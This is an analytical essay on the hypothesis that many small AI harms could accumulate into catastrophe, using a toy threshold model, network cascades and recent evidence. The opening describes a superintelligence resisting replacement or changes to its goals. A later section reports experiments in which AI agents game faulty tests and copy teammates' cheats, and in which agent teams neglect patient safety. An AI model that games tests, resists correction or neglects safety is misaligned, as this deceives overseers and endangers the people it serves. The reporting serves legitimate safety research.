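A hostile superintelligence could make a catastrophe permanent, because it would still be there to prevent a recovery. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's claim that it "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute part of the reasoning behind this claim, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's results point the other way. Even if Southan and colleagues are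 right, a superintelligence might resist people in order to keep its resources.

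## How repeated small harms reduce a society's resilience

Whether many small harms could leave a society too weak to survive an ordinary shock depends on how the harms spread and combine, and on whether the society has a threshold beyond which it collapses.

### From disturbance to collapse

Kasirzadeh bases her account of this process on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, the compounding of its effects, and an abrupt shift of the whole system into a different state.

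Suppose a bank's AI model for scoring loan applicants has a bug that makes it reject too many small businesses. This disturbance spreads when other banks buy the scores. It compounds if firms that can't borrow go bankrupt, because the next version of the model is trained on these bankruptcies, rates small businesses as worse risks, and rejects even more of them. Lending drops only a little each year until the transition, which comes if so many firms fail that the banks run short of money and stop lending to anyone.

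The disturbance can stop at any stage. Somebody may find the bug, other banks may use their own models, or a central bank may lend to the banks in trouble.

Kasirzadeh applies the four stages to three large parts of the global system. In the economy, AI takes over routine office work while the gains go mostly to people who can afford to adapt, which widens inequality. In politics, campaigns use AI to target voters with misinformation and personalised advertising, gradually shifting public opinion. In the military, states that build AI into their defences alter the balance of power, which influences what kinds of AI they develop next. She doesn't estimate how strong any of these links is.

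Small harms can compound, so their total effect depends on more than how many there are. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that an AI assistant's request for information may become more persuasive once a user trusts it, and that details a user shares for separate tasks may reveal more when somebody combines them. The order of events could also change how much harm they do. A later response can correct an earlier mistake, so a long series of interactions needn't end badly. Li and colleagues propose these mechanisms for researchers to investigate, mostly in individual users, and concluding that whole societies weaken in the same way would take a further step.

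### A toy model of a threshold

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes can cause sudden ones, but leaves it aside as too technical for her paper. One of its standard equations is short enough to work through here:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is how well society functions, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The number r stands for background conditions and falls as harms build up. The x term is a reinforcing feedback because the better a society works, the more means it has to keep itself working. The −x³ term keeps x from rising or falling without limit. Nobody has calibrated this toy model to a real society, its numbers have no units, and its only use is to show how a threshold behaves.

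When r is 0, society can settle at x = 1, the healthy state, or at x = −1, the collapsed state. The threshold between them is x = 0. After a shock, society returns to 1 if x is still above 0, but sinks to −1 without any further shock if x has fallen below 0.

As harms build up and r falls, the healthy state changes as follows (each figure is rounded separately).

| r | Healthy state | Threshold | Largest shock society can absorb | Recovery rate |
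|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| −0.35 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The healthy state is the level at which society functions when nothing disturbs it. Over the three rows, it falls by 29 percent, which people would notice but might well tolerate. The largest shock society can absorb is the distance from the healthy state down to the threshold. That distance shrinks by 71 percent because the threshold rises as the healthy state falls. Most of the damage is therefore to resilience, as it was for the family whose savings ran down.

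After a shock that lowers x by 0.5, society recovers in the first two rows but collapses in the third. In the first row, x drops from 1.00 to 0.50. In the second, it drops from 0.88 to 0.38, still above the threshold of 0.21. In the third, it drops from 0.71 to 0.21, below the threshold of 0.43.

The recovery rate is how quickly society makes up a small loss. If one unit of time were a year, society would make up half of the loss in about four months when r is 0, six months when r is −0.2, and sixteen months when r is −0.35. Recovery also slows before many sudden shifts in ecosystems, according to *Network resilience* (2020), so slowing recovery may serve as a warning.

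When r falls to about −0.385, the healthy state and the threshold meet at x ≈ 0.58 and both disappear. Only the collapsed state remains, so x drops to about −1.15. This is a fall of 1.73, compared with 0.42 during the whole build-up of harm before it. The collapse needs no outside shock, although a real society would probably experience one before reaching this point.

*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) distinguishes these two ways of tipping, one caused by a gradual change in conditions and the other by a random disturbance. It adds a third, caused by the speed of the change. This third way doesn't occur in the toy model if r falls slowly enough for x to keep up. AI might change conditions faster than that, and a society that could adjust to a given amount of automation over fifty years might not be able to do so in five.

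### Why repairing the damage may not be enough

After the collapse, people might repair enough of the damage to bring r back up to −0.35, where society was still healthy before. In the toy model, society stays collapsed because the collapsed state still exists at that value. It stays collapsed even when r returns to 0 and every harm is gone. Society recovers only once r rises above +0.385, so conditions have to become considerably better than they were before the harms began.

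This is hysteresis, meaning that the conditions that end a state differ from those that restore it. Between −0.385 and +0.385, whether society is healthy or collapsed depends on its history. In *Coupled catastrophes*, Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014) use the same equation and name the two turning points separately. One is where a system breaks out of its old state, and the other is the last point at which it can sustain the new one.

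Hysteresis makes a collapse hard to reverse but not permanent. Society could recover if r rose to +0.4, and nothing in the equation prevents that. Even at r = 0, a single effort large enough to lift x from −1 to just above 0 would let society recover the rest of the way by itself. For the collapse to be an existential catastrophe, something else would have to prevent the survivors from ever recovering in either way.

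### Failures that spread between systems

The toy model treats society as a single system, whereas Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about many parts that depend on one another. Brummitt and colleagues connect several copies of the equation, so that a healthy system raises its neighbour's x and a collapsed one lowers it.

Suppose two countries follow the toy model, and a tenth of the first country's x is added to the second country's r. The second country's own r is −0.3, which leaves it weak but safe. When the first country reaches its threshold and its x falls from 0.58 to −1.15, the second country's effective r drops from about −0.24 to about −0.42. That is past the threshold of −0.385, so the second country also collapses, though nothing inside it has changed. If its own r had been −0.2, it would have survived in a weaker condition.

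This weakening can affect a third country. Brummitt and colleagues show that a shift in one system may disturb a sturdy neighbour without tipping it, yet still enough to tip a fragile system on the neighbour's other side. They looked for this pattern in the Arab Spring, the protests that began in the Middle East and North Africa in late 2010. They used Facebook friendships to measure the ties between countries and found ten cases in which protests seemed to skip a country, such as from Egypt to Bahrain past Saudi Arabia. That was more than they found in 93 percent of the versions with randomly shuffled dates. They call the evidence circumstantial and describe their model as "two steps removed from reality".

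Kasirzadeh's source for cascades is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which models a network of power stations and a network of computers. Every computer needs electricity from one station, and that station needs the computer to control it. The links within each network are random. The researchers remove some of the power stations, and the computers that depend on them fail. Any station or computer cut off from the main cluster of its own network also stops working, and so does the computer or station that depends on it. Because the two networks have different links, each round of failures in one cuts off new parts of the other.

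A single network with an average of four links per node keeps a large working cluster until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes at random. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after losing about 39 percent. In general, the share of nodes that must survive is at least 1 divided by the average number of links for a single network, and at least 2.4554 divided by that number for the pair.

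The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas the working cluster in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. About 31 percent of the pair's nodes still work just before the threshold, and practically none do just after it. A designer who tested each network separately would overestimate how much damage the pair could take and would have no reason to expect a sudden collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected nodes help a single network survive random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

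Nodes in this paper's model fail because they lose something they need. None become overloaded, although Kasirzadeh cites the paper as showing how local failures overload other components. The difference matters when choosing safeguards, because a second supplier or a backup battery protects against lost supplies, while spare capacity protects against overload.

The sudden collapse happens only when the two networks depend heavily on each other. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models networks in which some nodes work independently. With few enough dependent nodes, the decline is gradual, although failures still pass back and forth. For example, in random networks of equal and fairly high connectedness, if every node in the first network depends on the second, the decline is gradual when less than about 21 percent of the second network's nodes depend on the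 first.

More realistic models can reverse the result. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the 2,383-node Polish power grid connected to a communication network. When a line fails in a real grid, the electricity takes other routes and may overload lines hundreds of miles away. Operators who can see this happening can reduce supply or demand in time to stop it. More connections between the networks made the grid safer in two of the three versions of the model. They made it less safe only in the third, where a failed communication node immediately shut down its part of the grid, which good engineering practice tries to prevent.

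More connections don't by themselves make a society fragile. AI could help a grid operator or a bank regulator spot trouble early enough to stop a cascade of failures. But if a hospital, a bank and a power company all depend on the same AI system and have no fallback, its failure could start a cascade. The accumulative hypothesis holds only if such dependence grows faster than the ability to contain failures.

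### Does society have a threshold?

The toy model's equation has a threshold built in, so the model's collapse is not evidence that a real society would collapse. The model also has only one threshold, whereas courts, banks and power grids may fail at different levels of stress. If so, a society would collapse in stages and have chances to respond between them.

The equation also uses a single measure of resilience for every AI harm. Biased hiring software, fake videos and job losses affect different people and institutions, so this approach needs evidence that they all weaken a common ability to withstand shocks. AI may also increase resilience, for instance if automation raises output and the taxes on it pay for better hospitals.

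The model also doesn't show that harms add up faster than people repair them, because its equation doesn't specify either rate. If new harms lowered r by 0.05 a year and repairs raised it by 0.03, r would go from 0 to the threshold in about 19 years. If repairs also raised it by 0.05 a year, r would never reach the threshold.

A system without a threshold responds differently to the same harms. In the equation dx/dt = 1 + r − x, which is also uncalibrated, society settles at 1 + r, so it functions at 1.00 when r is 0, at 0.80 when r is −0.2 and at 0.65 when r is −0.35. There is no abrupt change at −0.385. Society recovers from a shock of any size, always at the same rate, and returns to 1.00 if people undo the harms.

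At r = −0.35, this society is functioning worse than the one in the toy model, which is still at 0.71. Anyone who judged the two only by how well they function would worry more about the wrong one. So evidence that AI is making life steadily worse, or that society is coping fairly well, isn't enough to tell whether a collapse is coming.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use an economic model to show how good AI advice can erode shared knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. If an AI agent gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make this effort. Doctors then learn less, and the profession's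 general knowledge, which goes out of date without new work, begins to shrink. This makes their own effort less useful too, so they cut back further.

If people reduce their effort sharply enough, the model has a healthy state with plenty of shared knowledge, a collapsed state with none, and a threshold between them. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the threshold moves closer to the healthy state. Beyond a certain accuracy, the healthy state disappears and knowledge collapses whatever its starting level, much as in the toy model at −0.385. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a model with the same structure for people's capacity to adapt to new situations. It adds that users may finish tasks faster even as this capacity grows more slowly, so their current performance is a poor guide to how they would cope with a change.

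In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whether the collapsed state is a trap depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises. That burden is proportional to effort raised to some power. If the power is below 1.25, each extra bit of effort is only slightly more burdensome than the last, so people adjust their effort readily and a small stock of knowledge dies out. Above 1.25, a small stock grows back, so AI can erode shared knowledge without destroying it. In its summary of the model, the MIT Stone Center suggests that this is more likely in professions with mandatory training, where people keep learning with or without AI's help.

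Kallel and El Louadi (2026) write in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort. They also criticise the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in one extension of their model and find that some knowledge then survives even in the collapsed state. Their own example of AI helping scientists to design proteins suggests that the extension is closer to the truth than the basic model.

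The most relevant evidence that Kallel and El Louadi cite comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This decline matches the model's prediction for one field. But programmers may be doing the same thinking in private chats and company wikis, or spending the time they save on harder problems and publishing the answers. If enough of them publish, shared knowledge could grow even while people ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow.

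## A scenario of five interacting harms, compared with the evidence

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. In a perfect storm, several problems that people could manage one at a time arrive together and cause a disaster. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, these harms worsen for years before a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and market collapse, unrest and war follow.

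The story is an illustration, not a forecast, so the hypothesis could still be true even if many of the story's details turned out wrong. Data from 2025 and 2026 bear on several of the links in the story, some much more directly than others.

### The world of 2040

In the scenario, AI assistants, AI agents and internet-connected household devices run much of daily life. People use AI to produce so many convincing fake videos and false stories that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible. AI assistants also constantly manipulate individuals, adapting to how each person responds. Someone who falls for one false story becomes easier to fool again. The resulting distrust is most damaging after the blackouts, when it deepens social divisions and hampers efforts to restore order.

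The insecurity begins in people's homes, where criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators and steal identities. They link the devices into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The botnets become capable of attacking power grids, which prepares the way for the final attack. People can also no longer verify public documents, or even messages that seem to come from friends, which adds to the distrust. Meanwhile, private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but no pathogen appears in the collapse that follows.

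Mass surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships. People censor themselves because somebody might be watching, and they lose trust in the institutions that govern them. Kasirzadeh gives this loss of trust as one reason the world later fails to respond to the crisis together.

In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Few new jobs have replaced them because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Corporations have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technologies and currencies. AI trading systems react to one another so fast that markets have become unstable. Under these conditions, a blackout is enough to crash the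 markets, and the crash sets off unrest in the streets.

Rights infringement overlaps heavily with surveillance. Constant data collection violates people's privacy and discourages dissent, and AI systems enable discriminatory profiling. Kasirzadeh treats this harm as one of several that together leave the world unable to function, without giving it a separate step in the collapse.

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash, and protests and riots break out. AI errors that mattered little in ordinary times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with troubles at home to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which countries or armed groups may use AI without legal restraint.

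An attack that large might devastate even a healthy society, in which case the years of erosion would explain much less. Kasirzadeh also describes hardly any successful opposition to the five harms before 2040 and says little about what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

### Jobs

The economic part of the scenario has the best data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the monthly payrolls of a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms all used the payroll company ADP and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

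They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

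Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these figures do not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is larger at ADP's customers than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is a poor explanation. It also remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work.

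Researchers in France found a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall without the number of jobs falling.

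In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak labour market alone could produce that result.

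The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

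The scenario would require a much greater change. To eliminate 40 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025 by 2040, employers would have to cut about 3.3 percent of the remaining ones each year. An economy could cope with this if it created new jobs as quickly, so Kasirzadeh's more important assumption is that it wouldn't. Employment growth up to mid-2026 is only weak evidence against that assumption, because the AI systems of the 2030s may be able to do far more of the work.

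These studies also measured only effects on the labour market, not whether people who can't find a first job become more likely to riot or whether their difficulties make financial markets less stable. Whatever AI's actual effect on jobs has been, worry about it is already common. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62 percent of French people said that AI puts jobs at risk. That worry could influence politics before any large loss of jobs does.

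### Manipulation

American campaigns used AI heavily before the midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) that spending on such ads was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. The multiple is so large because spending in 2024 was at most about $62,000. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

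Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, which Fortune described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos that campaigns had made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI.

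The supply of AI-made political material has grown, and much of it is unlabeled. Spending shows how keen campaigns are to use AI, but it doesn't show how many voters they fooled or whether those voters came to distrust genuine footage. A fixed video is also much cruder than the manipulation in the scenario, where an AI assistant learns how each person responds and adjusts. To test that part, researchers would have to follow the same people long enough to see whether one successful deception makes them easier to deceive again.

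OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence campaigns, summarised in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), has a little more information about effects. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

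The Russian and Iranian operators both combined ChatGPT with old methods, such as front organisations and false identities. The social media comments were probably the easiest part to automate, and they seem to have achieved the least. This is some evidence that producing text was never the main obstacle to spreading propaganda. But OpenAI caught these operators, and more skilful ones might have escaped notice.

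### Cyberattacks and outages

There is better evidence for the security link, at least for its early stages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. CyberScoop covered the report in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

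The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. AI is therefore increasing the number of attacks, as in the scenario, but these attacks are far from able to shut down the grids of three continents. The centre's assessment is less reassuring the more organisations fail to follow good practice, because attackers can keep trying at little cost until they find one.

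A week earlier, a run of failures had somewhat resembled the beginning of Kasirzadeh's collapse. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack was responsible or that the outages were connected. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

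Large organisations often have outages, and some will fall in the same week by chance. Anyone watching for an accumulative catastrophe would need to know how often such clusters normally occur, and to trace how one failure caused the next. No known causal path links the November outages as a group.

AI did play an indirect part in at least one of them. Organisations are hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has discovered, and a hasty fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of repair work. Here an effort to reduce one AI risk caused a different kind of harm. The same repair can therefore act as both balancing and reinforcing feedback, which makes the two harder to distinguish. However, this outage involved a single agency, not a whole society.

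### Surveillance, trust and rights

To support this part of her scenario, Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the Polish authorities' use of the spyware Pegasus against civil society groups. She also cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues, which found that people in several societies censored themselves as AI surveillance was introduced.

The Greek and Polish cases show that surveillance can be abused in democracies, but a government can break into a phone without using AI. The study of self-censorship is closer to what the scenario requires, but it reports a correlation, and governments that already frighten their citizens may be more likely to buy surveillance systems. Neither kind of evidence shows whether AI is reducing trust in institutions, or by how much. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about trust before and after their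 government introduced an AI surveillance system, and ask the same questions somewhere that hadn't introduced one.

AI has already infringed some people's rights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites the AI Incident Database, which contains over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The survey's examples of such harms include biased hiring, biased lending and leaks of personal data. Such a database grows when harm becomes more common, but also when journalists pay more attention, so its size is a poor measure of how fast rights are eroding. It also doesn't record whether the people affected became less willing to trust officials in an emergency, the effect that would matter in the scenario's collapse.

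### How cheating and neglect spread among AI agents

Kasirzadeh also expects errors to grow as AI systems build on one another's flawed work. Researchers can test this in experiments, which they can't do with riots and blackouts.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their programs to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

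Agents that worked alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. He traced this to one sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

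Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards still cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat could do more, provided the system had not already accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 percent when it showed the cheat as accepted.

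The difference between 20 and 82 percent is especially relevant to Kasirzadeh's claim that checks on AI harm weaken over time. The same warning worked well in one condition of this experiment but mostly failed when the only change was that a cheat had already received approval.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 percent where honest agents posted warnings. Agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 percent of the time if they didn't. Some of this cheating may not have been copying, because agents in a separate experiment also cheated more often after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

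The cheating did not last, however. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Harm can't accumulate if it disappears whenever a new agent takes over. Companies could make the cheating persist by giving agents a shared memory or training new models on accepted work, though Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

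About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so we shouldn't conclude that one company's models are immune. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw.

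Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied neglect in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

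The researchers chose these goals so that nobody could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A budget averaging $1,000 per patient covers treatment for at most 14 people, so software that stayed within it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases, and in the task every missed case was fatal. The agents had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost.

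Teams generally gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of the cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for the other two. The gap did not always grow with capability. When agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

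Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams on safety across the models, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

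Group chats and mutual review did not reliably solve the problem. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This is encouraging because it is easy to do. The finding also suggests that if hospitals and power companies use teams of agents with no one responsible for the whole, those teams may be less safe than the agents appear when tested individually.

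### Does one harm make another worse?

Harms can add up without making one another worse. Suppose a blackout alone would cause 10 riots in a country, and a disinformation campaign alone would cause 5. If both together cause 15, the harms have only added up, but if they cause 40, each has amplified the other. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what happens with both harms, with each alone, and with neither.

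The evidence on labour, elections and security covers one harm at a time, and mostly concerns whether AI causes that harm. AI has clearly increased the supply of political fakes and the number of cyberattacks, but whether it has reduced hiring of young people is still disputed. None of these studies tests whether such harms go on to cause others, for example whether job loss leads to riots or distrust leads to a failed emergency response. They therefore don't show one AI harm amplifying another across a whole society.

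Grey and Segerie write that the categories of AI risk "overlap and amplify each other in practice". They suggest, for example, that someone misusing AI might corrupt a model's training, or that competition might push a company into releasing a badly aligned model. These mechanisms are plausible, but describing them does not show how strong they are.

The experiments on AI agents come closer to showing the interactions in the scenario. Vaid measured how an accepted cheat undermined a warning, which is an interaction between a harm and a safeguard. He could show what caused it because he controlled what each agent saw. But his largest network had 256 agents, with no courts, newspapers or elections to correct them. His percentages are therefore not estimates for a society, and people may not copy one another's misconduct as readily as these agents did.

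Kasirzadeh says researchers still have to build models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data and controlled experiments. Past blackouts would be a reasonable place to start. If the scenario is right about distrust, then among blackouts of equal length, those in places where people already distrusted officials should have led to more unrest and slower recovery.

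## Whether a gradual catastrophe needs a final trigger

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, five harms weaken the world for years, but it collapses only after a cyberattack on three continents. She calls the attack "the tipping point", and her definition of the accumulative hypothesis includes a "triggering event". A sceptic could argue that the attack is the real catastrophe, and that the accumulative pathway is only a decisive one preceded by years of harm.

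Ord's idea of a catastrophe seems to support the sceptic. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Taken literally, this definition excludes decades of accumulating damage, however badly they end.

Ord probably didn't mean anything so strict. He goes on to call the decisive moment "the point where we failed", and such a point could pass unnoticed. In a 2019 talk, he also said that the "descent" into a permanent totalitarian regime would be much like extinction, and such a descent can take decades.

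*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys possible definitions, one of which requires no single event. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future (its probability-weighted average value) has fallen by a large enough fraction. Suppose this value falls by 5 percent every year and a loss of half is enough. No single year comes close to being a catastrophe, but the first 14 years together are one, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. If the loss had to be 90 percent, it would take 45 years.

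Greaves slightly prefers a different definition, one based on the evidence people have, but it doesn't require a catastrophe to be quick either. So the sceptic can't settle the question by definition. All gradual catastrophes might still end with a decisive shock in practice, but whether they would depends on how the causes work.

### A shock that would have come anyway

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's general account is much smaller than the attack in her scenario. She writes that once social systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could start the failures that bring them down. Modest shocks are common, so one would eventually occur.

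Suppose a society is so weak that each year, independently of other years, there is a 20 percent chance of a shock large enough to topple it. The chance of getting through ten years without such a shock is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the chance of a collapse within ten years is about 89 percent. If the police foil a cyberattack that would have toppled this society, it lasts about five more years on average before another shock, such as a bank failure or a drought, topples it.

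The table shows how the danger changes as smaller and more common shocks become sufficient. The yearly chances are invented.

| Yearly chance of a large enough shock | Chance of at least one within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 years |
| 2% | 18% | 50 years |
| 20% | 89% | 5 years |
| 60% | 99.99% | 20 months |

A healthy society might be in the top row, where only an enormous shock could topple it. As harms wear down its resilience, it moves down the table, even if the shocks it faces stay the same.

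This also helps to separate the build-up's contribution from the trigger's. In the 20 percent row, the chance of a collapse within a decade is already 89 percent on the day before the shock, if nobody is going to repair the damage. The shock raises it to 100 percent. Although daily life was still normal before the shock, humanity had already lost most of its future in expected value.

But suppose people would have finished repairing the damage in two years. The chance of a large enough shock in that time was only 36 percent, so the shock that did occur made a much bigger difference. A trigger is replaceable only if society would have stayed weak long enough for another to occur.

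Greaves considers an extreme case in which somebody helps a stranger across the road and, through an unpredictable chain of consequences, causes a permanent dictatorship a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that causes such a loss, then helping the stranger was one. She finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong. Calling a modest bank failure an existential catastrophe because it made a fragile world collapse is less strange, since bank failures are at least harmful, but both descriptions ignore why such a small event was enough.

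Few other shocks could replace the attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which cuts off electricity on three continents at once. But she presents the attack as the culmination of years of worsening cyberattacks, not simply as bad luck, so the build-up both weakens society and produces a bigger shock.

Nuclear weapons show why it helps to distinguish these two effects. Kasirzadeh likens the accumulative pathway to nuclear proliferation, in which each new weapon adds a little to the danger. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whose views Cappelen and colleagues summarise, treats a nuclear holocaust as decisive. Both descriptions are reasonable, because states build their arsenals over decades and could use them in an afternoon. But a bigger arsenal mainly increases the size of the eventual shock, which means it adds more to the hazard than to the vulnerability, in the terms Liu and colleagues borrowed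 from disaster research. If AI mainly made one enormous attack possible, the sceptic would have a good case for calling the result decisive.

### A collapse without a shock

Near the bottom of the table, almost any mishap is enough to trigger collapse. In the toy model of a threshold, still more accumulated harm removes the healthy state altogether, and society then slides into collapse without a trigger.

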